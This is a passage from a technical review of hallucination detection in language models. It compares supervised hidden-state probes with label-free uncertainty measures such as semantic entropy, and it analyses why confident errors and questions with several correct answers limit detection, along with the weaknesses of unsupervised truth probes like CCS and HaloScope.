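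Training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe was trained on the same labels as SAPLMA but scored below all ten detectors that used no labels. Its scores were between 0.59 and 0.61 on all four models, below perplexity each time. Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee good performance either. On Qwen3-8B, white-box detectors averaged 0.650 and gray-box detectors 0.646.

Some scores for two of the methods may be wrong, though this doesn't affect the top of the table. On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy has the same score as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets, probably because the code uses the token probabilities of the single answer when it lacks those of the samples. HaloScope's scores for the two Llama models are identical to two decimal places on nine datasets, which looks like a copying error.

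### Where the gap is large and where it disappears

Most of SAPLMA's lead over self-evaluation on Qwen3-8B comes from two datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, SAPLMA scored 0.857 and self-evaluation 0.604. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, the scores were 0.734 and 0.567. Without these two datasets, the overall gap would shrink from 3.9 points to 1.6. Self-evaluation outscored SAPLMA on five datasets, including CoQA and the coding test HumanEval.

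Labels helped most reliably with tool calls, where the model has to pick the right tool and write the call in a fixed format. SAPLMA beat the best label-free detector there by 8 to 15 points on all four models, possibly because mistakes in such a rigid format follow patterns that a classifier can learn.

On Llama-3.2-3B, some unsupervised detectors beat the supervised probe SAPLMA by a wide margin. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.700 on news summaries, compared with 0.566 for SAPLMA. On multilingual reading comprehension, SAR scored 0.803 and SAPLMA 0.680.

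The supervised probe's lead also varied with the language model. SAPLMA's overall lead over self-evaluation was 3 points on Qwen3-14B and 9 on Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead over perplexity ranged from 5 points on Qwen3-14B to 11 on Qwen3-8B, a larger difference than between Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the variation is probably noise, because some test sets are small. With Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA has 1,964 test answers, while HumanEval has 33. On HumanEval, self-evaluation scores 0.867 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.97) and SAPLMA scores 0.778 (0.56 to 0.94). The overall average still weights TriviaQA and HumanEval equally.

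HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, seems to have very few usable answers for Qwen3-8B. All 17 scores on it are multiples of 1/128, so they must come from 64 or 128 pairs, each with one hallucination and one correct answer. Without this dataset, MIND would lead SAPLMA by just under a point, and self-evaluation would still trail SAPLMA by about 4 points.

Small datasets also give a probe few labeled answers to train on. If 33 answers are a fifth of HumanEval, its training set has only about 100. Li and colleagues used even fewer in a separate timing test, which took up to 100 examples from each of four datasets and left about 60 for training and 20 for testing. The AUROCs reported with the timings don't match the full results, so they apparently come from these small runs. SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and perplexity 0.77 in the small runs, compared with 0.72 and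 0.67 on the full versions of the same datasets. Scores from 20 test answers are rough, but a reversal this large suggests that 60 labels are too few for SAPLMA.

Once trained on enough labels, SAPLMA is also fast. It processed 100 examples in 4.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 for perplexity, 174 for self-evaluation and more than 430 for most methods that draw samples. For a user without time for the extra generation, the relevant comparison is therefore between SAPLMA and perplexity, which trails it by 5 to 11 points.

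### Which detectors really did without labels?

*OpenHalDet* doesn't classify MIND, CCS, HaloScope or the semantic entropy probe as label-free, although Li and colleagues describe the probe as learning from semantic entropy.

*OpenHalDet* trains its semantic entropy probe on correctness, so despite its name it is an accuracy probe. The original method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which removes the need for truth labels in training and repeated sampling at test time. That paper compares it with separate "accuracy probes" trained on correctness. The *OpenHalDet* version scored 0.778 on Llama-3.1-8B, close to SAPLMA's 0.784, but only 0.622 on Qwen3-8B.

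The comparison depends most on how MIND is classified. If it is counted as unsupervised, the best unsupervised detector beat SAPLMA on two of the four models and trailed it by less than 3 points on the others. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* suggests that training on labels helps MIND considerably. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, MIND ran as an unsupervised method and mostly did worse than asking the model to judge its own answers. In *OpenHalDet*, the label-trained version beat this kind of self-evaluation on all four models. The datasets differ, so this is only indirect evidence.

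Ten detectors remain after removing the four that used labels in training or tuning and the three openly supervised ones. The best of the ten on each model compares with the best label-trained detector as follows:

| Model | Best label-free detector | AUROC | Best label-trained detector | AUROC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Self-evaluation | 0.718 | SAPLMA | 0.757 | 3.9 |
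| Qwen3-14B | Self-evaluation | 0.706 | MIND | 0.757 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 0.732 | SAPLMA | 0.784 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.693 | MIND | 0.755 | 6.2 |

These gaps slightly understate how far the label-free detectors trail. The second column includes three different detectors, and choosing the right one for each model would have required labelled answers. Using self-evaluation for all four models would give an average of 0.698, almost 6 points below SAPLMA's 0.755.

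Even these ten detectors had some help from labels, because Li and colleagues use the test-set labels to choose the direction of every detector's scores, much as Burns and colleagues did for CCS. This matters most on the smallest datasets. With 33 answers, choosing the direction this way would raise the average AUROC of random scores from 0.50 to about 0.59.

The correction should have little effect on a detector that usually ranks answers the right way round. On Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation scored below 0.60 on three datasets. If all three rankings had been the wrong way round, its overall score without the correction would be 0.700 instead of 0.718, and it would trail SAPLMA by nearly 6 points instead of 4.

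SAPLMA has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained and tested on answers from the same dataset. Its lead could be smaller on new kinds of questions.

### Errors inside long answers

A single verdict per answer works badly for a page of text that is mostly right. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead scored individual names, dates, numbers and citations. They had open models write long answers full of specific details. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and marked whether it found support.

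The researchers trained a linear probe near the end of the model to predict these verdicts token by token. They scored each name or date by its highest-scoring token, and did the same for perplexity and entropy. For semantic entropy, they cut the text off just before the name or date, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning.

The gaps were larger than in *OpenHalDet*. On LongFact, the main set of long answers, perplexity had the best label-free score for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.76, and the linear probe scored 0.85. For Llama-3.3-70B, the three label-free methods all scored about 0.71 and the probe scored 0.87. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, perplexity caught 36% of the smaller model's hallucinated details and the probe caught 59%. The gap was even wider on medical questions, which were not in the training data.

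The results were different for short answers. On TriviaQA, the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. On mathematics problems, semantic entropy scored 0.852 and the probe 0.845. With the 70B model, the probe led on both datasets. It also led on TriviaQA with the 8B model when the researchers trained the probe together with small add-on weights inside the model.

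The TriviaQA test included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This probably makes short answers look easier to score than they usually are. Long answers may be difficult for uncertainty measures because a passage can often continue in several true ways. If a biography could mention any of four real awards next, the model will be uncertain about which name comes next even if it can name all four correctly.

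The probe may have had an advantage because the same annotator, Claude Sonnet, supplied both its training labels and the test labels. The probe could have learned some of Sonnet's mistakes and scored higher by repeating them. These mistakes are common enough to matter. A human checker agreed with Sonnet on 84% of 50 details, and in a test with planted errors, Sonnet found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with Claude Opus 4, the probe's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.92. This suggests that the probe had not merely learned Sonnet's mistakes, although the two Claude models may well share some.

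The training labels were expensive. Annotating a long answer cost about $0.70, so the roughly 22,000 used to train the main probes cost around $15,000. The researchers released the data and found that labels for one model's answers could train a good probe on another model.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the same kind of data and reported an even wider gap for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.51 for entropy to 0.90 for a linear probe. But its accuracy and AUROC columns are identical, so at least one must be wrong, and the result deserves little weight.

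### Larger and newer models

The gap in *OpenHalDet* persists with a larger model. Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, though only on seven datasets. Self-evaluation was again the best label-free detector, averaging 0.740, while MIND, which is trained on labels, averaged 0.796.

When a commercial model's hidden states are not public, outside researchers can only train a classifier on the model's outputs. Label-free detectors can score respectably on such models. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), semantic entropy's scores on GPT-4o ranged from 0.67 on two question-answering sets to 0.85 on code.

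*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares label-free scores with supervised classifiers on up to seven datasets per model. The classifiers came first on four of seven datasets with GPT-4.1-mini and three of seven with GPT-5.1. With the newer GPT-5.4, label-free methods led or tied for first on six of seven. A probe on GPT-5.4's hidden states might still beat them, but only OpenAI could train one.

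## Why do measures of uncertainty miss many errors?

Much of SAPLMA's lead over self-evaluation on Qwen3-8B came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text can repeat it with complete confidence, and a measure of uncertainty will then miss the error. Conversely, a model that has learned several right answers to a question may spread its probability over all of them and look uncertain, although none of them is wrong. Errors tend to come with uncertainty, but these exceptions limit how well any uncertainty-based detector can perform.

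### Errors that a model repeats

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, computed from five sampled answers per question, averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is so small that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for supervised probes.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define repeated mistakes by comparing a model's greedy answer, which it writes by always picking the most likely token, with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entail one another, and an inconsistent error if any of the samples differs in meaning.

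Among nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

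To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers. These are the average AUROCs over four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) and both datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
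|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A probe trained on labels from the same dataset outperforms semantic entropy mainly on self-consistent errors, which are mistakes that the model repeats. Semantic entropy trails the probe by 34 points on these errors but does almost as well on inconsistent ones.

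The AUROC of 0.46 follows almost directly from how self-consistent errors are defined. Tan and colleagues select them with the same kind of entailment check that semantic entropy uses, so most of them get the lowest possible entropy. Some correct answers vary a little between samples and therefore rank as more suspicious than these errors, which pulls the AUROC below 0.5.

The drops for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition uses neither token probabilities nor hidden states. Token probability falls close to chance, and even the probes lose 10 to 14 points. P(True) holds up best among the label-free methods, which may help explain why self-evaluation did so well in *OpenHalDet*.

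### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors come from patterns in the training data that usually hold. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such patterns on purpose. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer, and trained small models on texts describing half of them. A setting, $\rho$, controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most of these failed when it was 0.9, including a linear probe on hidden states.

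Token probabilities stop helping when a model gives its wrong answers the same probability as its right ones. Suppose that 90% of the people with a certain surname were born in the same city. When asked where a stranger with that surname was born, a model that has learned the pattern names the city and assigns it a probability of about 0.9. The answer is wrong for about one stranger in ten, but the probability is the same for all of them.

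The same researchers tested for this effect in real models with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a rough proxy for $\rho$, they used the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the question's subject and those that mention the model's answer. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and more consistent where the overlap was high. Correct answers could explain part of that rise, since they also tend to share articles with the question's subject. But for two smaller open models, detection got steadily worse as the overlap grew, and most detectors were barely above chance where it was highest.

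A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then varied the prompt in ways that resemble ordinary use until the model made a mistake. Between 9% and 43% of these mistakes counted as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. For Mistral-7B, measured by semantic entropy, the figures were 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions.

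Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated mistakes from correct answers in a balanced sample, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain these results. However, the percentages exclude questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, so they are not the share of confident mistakes among all errors.

Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's mistakes had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that after training on human preferences, a model's ten sampled answers all had the same meaning for 40% of TruthfulQA questions, or 79% by a looser test of similarity. Detectors that rely on disagreement between samples give all such questions the same score, so their AUROC on these questions is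 exactly 0.5. The entropy of the token probabilities still carried a weak signal on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.60.

### Adding a second model

Different models seldom share their self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same mistake. Tan and colleagues therefore feed each answer to a second model and train another probe on that model's hidden states. The combined score is

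$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\mathcal{M}} + \lambda\,s_{\mathcal{V}},$$

where $s_{\mathcal{M}}$ comes from the model that wrote the answer, $s_{\mathcal{V}}$ comes from the second model, and validation data determine the weight $\lambda$. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other one.

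Part of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-72B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.869, but the best $\lambda$ was 1, which gives the smaller model's hidden states no weight. Llama-3.2-3B is a better test of whether two models complement each other. Its probe scored 0.813 alone, slightly less than the original probe, and the two together scored 0.845.

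These probes need truth labels, but a second model can also help detectors that read only text. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested how much one model's samples can reveal about its errors. They trained a neural network on truth labels to predict errors from the entailment scores between sampled answers, the same information that semantic entropy uses. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing formula performed nearly as well as the trained network for all three models tested. A better formula for the same samples would therefore gain little, although the best existing formula varied and choosing it requires labels.

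Xue and colleagues then added entailment scores between the model's answers and those of a second model. The trained network now did clearly better, even in some cases where the second model was weaker. A weighted average of disagreement among the model's own answers and disagreement between the two models did nearly as well as the network. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes a similar combination, using a few models of similar size.

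### Right answers that look uncertain

A model may also split its probability among several correct answers. Suppose it divides its answers evenly between "Elsa" and "Anna" when asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and between G12C and G12D when asked about sotorasib. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, although both princesses are correct and only one of the protein variants is.

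Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can tell such cases apart from the model's distribution over answers alone. They separate two quantities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the true answers, and it is zero when a question has only one. Epistemic uncertainty is the distance between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model's distribution $p$:

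$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If a question has one right answer, the epistemic term is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees that $p$ is well below 1. If the model's answers split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the right one has a probability of at most 0.6. Low entropy indicates a correct answer only if the model rarely makes confident mistakes, and self-consistent errors violate that assumption. If a question has several right answers, high entropy may only mean that the model divides its probability among them.

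In their experiments, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.52 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with several correct answers. These scores measure how well semantic entropy ranks questions by epistemic uncertainty, with $p^*$ estimated from how often facts appear in Wikipedia. A model that always answers "Elsa" never gets the *Frozen* question wrong, yet its distribution is far from $p^*$. The results therefore overstate the problem for someone who only wants to catch false answers.

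Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested ordinary correctness. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one missing a crucial detail. They then discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how quickly the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is the best possible order.

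All 16 detectors did worse when several answers were acceptable. Averaged over five models, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, for perplexity from 0.56 to 0.37, and for stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.26. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ right answers, each gets $1/N$, so a detector based on probability rates each answer as less reliable when the model knows more of them.

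When questions were missing details, however, the models almost never asked what was meant. They settled on one reading and answered confidently, so these answers looked less uncertain than ordinary wrong ones. Semantic entropy's score fell to 0.44 on a mix of these questions and the single-answer ones, partly because a strict marking rule counted every reply to an incomplete question as wrong unless it asked for clarification.

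Ambiguous questions also occur in datasets that researchers treat as unambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, put their share of TriviaQA at about 16%. One example is a question about how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong, while one that also estimated the question's ambiguity put the chance near zero.

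On TriviaQA, using estimated ambiguity raised semantic entropy's score for Qwen3-14B from 0.64 to 0.76 on Goloburda and colleagues' scale. Using the ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.67. The estimates come from a model that takes uncertainty measures as input, so they may add information about errors as well as ambiguity. The smaller gain is probably the better estimate of how much ambiguity lowers the score.

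Ambiguous questions do not always produce varied answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. *MAQA* (2024) reports that AUROC fell much less on ambiguous questions than on questions that ask for several answers.

### How high can the AUROC go?

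A simple calculation shows how much these exceptions can cost. Suppose that a detector can only tell confident answers from uncertain ones and cannot rank answers within either group. If 40% of errors look confident and 20% of correct answers look uncertain, pairs of one error and one correct answer divide as follows:

| Error looks | Correct answer looks | Share of pairs | Credit per pair | Contribution to AUROC |
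|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Confident | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.12 | ½ | 0.06 |
| Confident | Confident | 0.32 | ½ | 0.16 |
| Confident | Uncertain | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.70. If every correct answer looked confident, it would be 0.80. In general, when a share $a$ of errors look confident and a share $b$ of correct answers look uncertain,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

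The base rate of hallucinations does not affect the limit. The calculation assumes that the correctness labels are right and that confident errors look identical to confident correct answers. Any further clue, such as the weak signal that Liu found in token entropy or the answers of a second model, raises the limit. The shares of 40% and 20% are only illustrations, because nobody has measured them across the usual benchmarks.

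The results from Tan and colleagues give a less idealised version. If the correct answers stay the same, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs on each kind. With 10% self-consistent errors, semantic entropy would score 0.84 and the probe trained on the same dataset 0.90. With 40%, they would score 0.71 and 0.87. The gap grows from 6 points to 15 although neither detector has changed. (This is approximate for the probe, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate one for each kind of error.)

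### Were these detectors meant to catch every error?

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed could have produced a different answer. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because of bad training data, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that these errors have different causes and "need to be handled separately".

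Their own tests nevertheless counted every wrong answer as an error, so they call the average AUROC of 0.79 a lower bound for confabulations. If a fifth of the errors were systematic and semantic entropy did no better than chance on those, it would have scored 0.86 on the rest. That is close to the 0.88 that Tan and colleagues measured on inconsistent errors, which supports the lower-bound claim.

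Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, because semantic entropy beat a supervised classifier that can in principle detect other kinds too. This is weak evidence because the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and used only the last layer, which is often not the best one. On Qwen3-8B in *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA, which is also a supervised classifier, did much better than semantic entropy.

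A test that pools all errors therefore doesn't fairly measure whether semantic entropy does what its designers intended. But a test restricted to confabulations would be partly circular, because it would select errors whose samples disagree and then check whether a measure of disagreement detects them. The pooled score is also the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answers, because readers are at least as likely to believe a confident mistake as an arbitrary one.

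Pooling can also inflate a detector's score. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain replies, such as "I don't know", more often than confident errors. A benchmark that counts those replies as hallucinations gives detectors credit for finding errors that the reader can already see. Li and colleagues avoided this in *OpenHalDet* by leaving out abstentions.

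Kim and colleagues propose reporting openly uncertain replies separately and dividing confident errors by whether any rewording of the question or change of sampling settings produces the right answer. They call a confident error a confabulation if no such change corrects it. Farquhar and colleagues use nearly the reverse definition, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. A detector's score on "confabulations" therefore means little unless the definition is stated.

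## Why is it hard to find truth in hidden states without labels?

A model's hidden states often differ between a correct answer and an error, even a self-consistent one, and several detectors try to detect this difference without truth labels. CCS and HaloScope look for a geometric pattern that truth ought to produce. MIND, semantic entropy probes and a 2025 method called IRIS train a classifier on guessed labels. This is hard because hidden states represent much more than truth, and a method without labels may pick out a different feature.

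### CCS and its loss function

Burns and colleagues start from the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The two texts in a CCS pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", should therefore get opposite verdicts. The most obvious difference between their hidden states comes from the last word. CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

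A linear probe then converts each hidden state into a probability that the text is true, $p(x^+)$ for "Yes" and $p(x^-)$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence term on the right pushes the lower probability towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

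The loss doesn't determine which group of statements is true and which is false, because a probe that gets every question wrong with complete confidence also has a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to identify the false group without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the group containing these conjunctions should be the false one.

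"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets with two possible answers per question. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for a bias towards one answer, had an accuracy of 67.2%. A linear probe trained on labels with logistic regression reached 83.7%.

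One experiment suggested that CCS could find what a model had learned even when its output was wrong. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the UnifiedQA model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unfamiliar.

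### Other features fit the objective equally well

Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than truth would satisfy the CCS objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the 2024 work on semantic entropy.)

A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0. For most datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions. There are $2^{600}$ ways to assign "yes" and "no" to 600 questions, and each has a probe with zero loss.

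This shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS would find them. A linear probe may be unable to express some of them, but with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, it has enough weights to fit almost any assignment of answers to 600 questions. The assignment it learns depends mostly on which feature stands out in the hidden states.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this by asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS had worked well on the original prompts, but on the altered ones its accuracy at judging reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, failed in the same way.

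"Banana" survives the subtraction step even though it appears in both texts of a pair, probably because the model encodes "positive" and "negative" slightly differently when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" does. Subtracting one average over all the prompts leaves that difference in place.

A more realistic version of the experiment inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. They could have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the proposed answer.

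In another test, the opinion was only implied. The prompt's examples showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers on new texts about companies, but PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right topic.

The researchers planted these distractions, so the experiments show that CCS can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary data. Their test on TruthfulQA is closer to ordinary use. It compared a default prompt with two other reasonable prompts that told the model to interpret questions literally. With Chinchilla, the literal prompts gave better accuracy than the default. There is no principled way to choose the best prompt without labels.

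In 2022, Collin Burns argued that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and find the right one. If so, a few dozen labels might be enough to identify it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe helps a model predict their writing, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

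*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts part of the criticism, noting that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, "Yes" versus "No", and implicitly relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. Subtracting a separate average for each cluster of similar prompts could remove a distraction such as "Banana", but it would not show whether what remains is the model's own knowledge or its representation of someone else's.

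### When topic varies more than truth

A small calculation shows how a prominent feature can make truth hard to find. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for truth and one for topic, and half the answers are hallucinations. On the truth axis, correct answers average 0 and hallucinations average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. On the topic axis, answers vary with a standard deviation of 5, whether or not they are correct.

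If two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Labels would reveal the truth axis, where $d = 1$ and the AUROC is 0.76. PCA, which has no labels, looks for the direction in which the answers vary most. The variance is 25 on the topic axis and only 1.25 on the truth axis (1 within each group and 0.25 from the gap between them). PCA therefore picks topic, and its AUROC is 0.5. It would pick truth only if the gap were more than 9.8 standard deviations, at which point the two groups would hardly overlap.

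Contrast pairs avoid this problem. Both texts in a pair share a topic, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the topic out. This subtraction seems to account for most of CCS's success. When Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences, without the CCS loss, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. But an open question such as "Which protein does sotorasib target?" has no single opposite answer to subtract, so a detector for ordinary chatbot output usually has to work without contrast pairs.

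HaloScope does without them. Du and colleagues collect unlabelled answers from a model, subtract the average hidden state and find the $k$ directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ along which the states vary most. Each answer then gets the score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle^2,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the centred hidden state, the angle brackets measure how far it extends along a direction, and $\sigma_j$ gives more weight to directions with more variation. Answers with high scores become the pseudo-hallucinations for HaloScope's classifier, which detected hallucinations better than the raw score on all four datasets tested with Llama 2.

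The method assumes that most answers are true and cluster near the centre, while hallucinations lie further out. In the toy case with $k = 1$, it would flag answers on unusual topics, and its score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Finding the truth axis would not help if there were equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, because the two groups would lie equally far from the centre on opposite sides, and squaring would remove the difference between them. If only 20% of the answers were hallucinations, the centre would move towards the correct answers, and the AUROC on the truth axis would be 0.59.

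HaloScope's score works better when hallucinations are more scattered than truthful answers. If the two groups had the same average but hallucinations had twice the standard deviation, the AUROC would be 0.70. HaloScope's performance therefore depends on whether a model's hallucinations are more scattered in the chosen layer, which is one reason its validation set of 100 answers matters so much.

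Du and colleagues report that HaloScope, their label-free detector, reaches an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.810 for the same kind of classifier trained on truth labels. That gap is much smaller than for most label-free detectors, but the test set has only about 200 questions. Training on 500 unlabelled answers gave 0.755, and training on 512 gave 0.786. Twelve more answers can hardly explain that gain, so chance variation is probably about as large as the gap to the supervised classifier. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained on the 100 validation answers. Other papers report much lower scores for HaloScope.

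### How much of the signal is a shift in the average?

In the toy case, truth only moves the average hidden state. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found something similar in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the average hidden state of the correct answers and that of the hallucinations, and studied the direction from one to the other. These are the AUROCs of classifiers trained on labels, averaged over three datasets per model:

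| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| The mean-shift direction and four others | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The mean-shift direction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with about 5% for the truth axis in the toy case. A method that looks for the largest variation would therefore probably miss it. In the same tests, CCS averaged 0.537 and HaloScope 0.606.

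The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence for a simple signal than it looks. Removing the direction between two averages makes them coincide, so a linear classifier can no longer separate the two groups, whatever other differences exist between them. The comparison with a small neural network is better evidence. The network can learn curved boundaries, yet its score never differed from the best linear probe's by more than 0.002.

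The real hidden states were also less tidy than the toy case. On TruthfulQA, a classifier that used labels to combine the five directions with the most variation reached an AUROC of 0.795. These directions thus carried some information about truth, but extracting it required labels.

These results come from what Lee and colleagues call a paired-example setting, in which the datasets supply both correct and hallucinated answers and the model only reads them. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, they applied the direction learned from such pairs to the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions and got an AUROC of 0.477. The mean shift between the model's own right and wrong answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A model's own answers may still have a simple signal, but it is different from the one in the table.

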